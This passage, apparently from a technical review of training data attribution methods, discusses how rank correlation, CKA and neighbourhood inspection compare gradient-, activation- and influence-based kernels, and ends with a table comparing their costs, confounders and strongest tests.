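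Their predictor has one input and no constant, so it can only follow the first method's order or reverse it. Its accuracy, which they present as a separate kind of agreement that rank correlation can miss, is therefore roughly (1 + |τ|)/2. Here τ is Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that both methods order alike minus the share that they order differently. An accuracy of 0.65 corresponds to a correlation of 0.3 or −0.3.

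This formula may explain one of their puzzling results. Plain gradient similarity and the method with the inverse Hessian predicted each other's rankings well, but their average rank correlation was negligible. Correlations of 0.5 for one document and −0.5 for another would average to zero, yet both give an accuracy of 0.75. The direction of the relationship probably varies between documents or models. An unstable inverse Hessian could cause this, because it can reverse the sign of an influence score. This disagreement is serious for a map, because reversing the sign turns a sample's nearest neighbours into its most distant ones.

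The high CKA between these two methods doesn't rule out such reversals. For the inverse Hessian, Schoenegger and Roth compared the vectors H⁻¹g(z), whose inner product is g(z)ᵀH⁻²g(z′). Squaring H⁻¹ makes any negative eigenvalues positive, so this kernel can resemble gradient similarity even if the influence scores have changed sign.

CKA may also overstate how closely the attention summary agrees with BM25, the word-based search method. This pair had a relatively high CKA, but their rankings agreed only weakly. Both methods use features that are never negative, and the printed CKA formula doesn't centre them, which by itself can make two tables look alike. Long documents may also have larger values in both tables.

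Schoenegger and Roth read 60 pairs of neighbourhoods to see what the methods responded to. BM25 often matched documents because they shared a prompt template. Gradients, last-token activations and one of the embeddings often placed refusals of unsafe requests near statements of the model's knowledge cutoff date. These two kinds of document share little except that the response doesn't solve a task, so the similarity may come from the type of response. The researchers did not retrain any models to check the scores, and they used only the gradients of LoRA's added weights. Their results therefore show that the methods disagree, but not which one is more accurate.

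Activations may contain the information that a gradient kernel uses even when activation and gradient kernels agree poorly. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy* trains embeddings to reproduce a gradient kernel from activations alone, so that comparing a new image with the training set needs no gradients. If such embeddings work well, the activations do contain the information, and plain cosine similarity gives it too little weight.

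The main reason to look for substitutes is that gradients take a lot of compute and storage. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* estimates that computing gradients for a set of samples takes about as much work as training on them. Even shortened gradients can take up a lot of space. Kreer and colleagues cite a system, TrackStar, that needs up to 87 terabytes to index a large collection of web text.

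### The kernels side by side

The tests in the last column of the table measure different things, so their results can't be used to rank the kernels. Retraining tests check whether a method predicts the effect of changing the data, while tests with known groups or features check whether it recovers a particular structure.

| Kernel | What it compares | Labels needed | Cost | Main confounder | Strongest test passed |
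|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | What the network computes at a chosen layer | No | One partial run per sample | Activations that the output ignores | Jiang and colleagues recovered four known groupings of news paragraphs with filtered SAE features |
| Output gradients | How the outputs depend on the weights | No | One gradient per sample and output | Gradient length and the network's design | Lin recovered known features of modular addition that strengthened during training |
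| Loss gradients | How the losses depend on the weights | Yes | One gradient per sample | Shared labels or next tokens | Hanawa and colleagues found the right hidden subclass in 75 per cent of cases |
| Datamodels | Which training samples affect the predictions | Yes | Thousands of trained networks | The size of the training subsets | Over 90 per cent of predicted misclassifications occurred after retraining |
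| Influence functions and TRAK | Gradients weighted by curvature | Yes | One gradient per sample and an estimate of curvature | Approximations to the Hessian | TRAK predicted retraining about as well as datamodels that needed over 100 times the computation |
| Loss kernel | How the losses vary under weight noise | Yes | One run per sample for every draw | Shared labels and the choice of γ | Kreer and colleagues predicted retraining on CIFAR-10 about as well as with EK-FAC |
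| Susceptibilities | How components respond to extra weight on a sample | Yes | Many draws, with a measurement for every component | The choice of components | Snikkers and colleagues identified the known structure of small automata |
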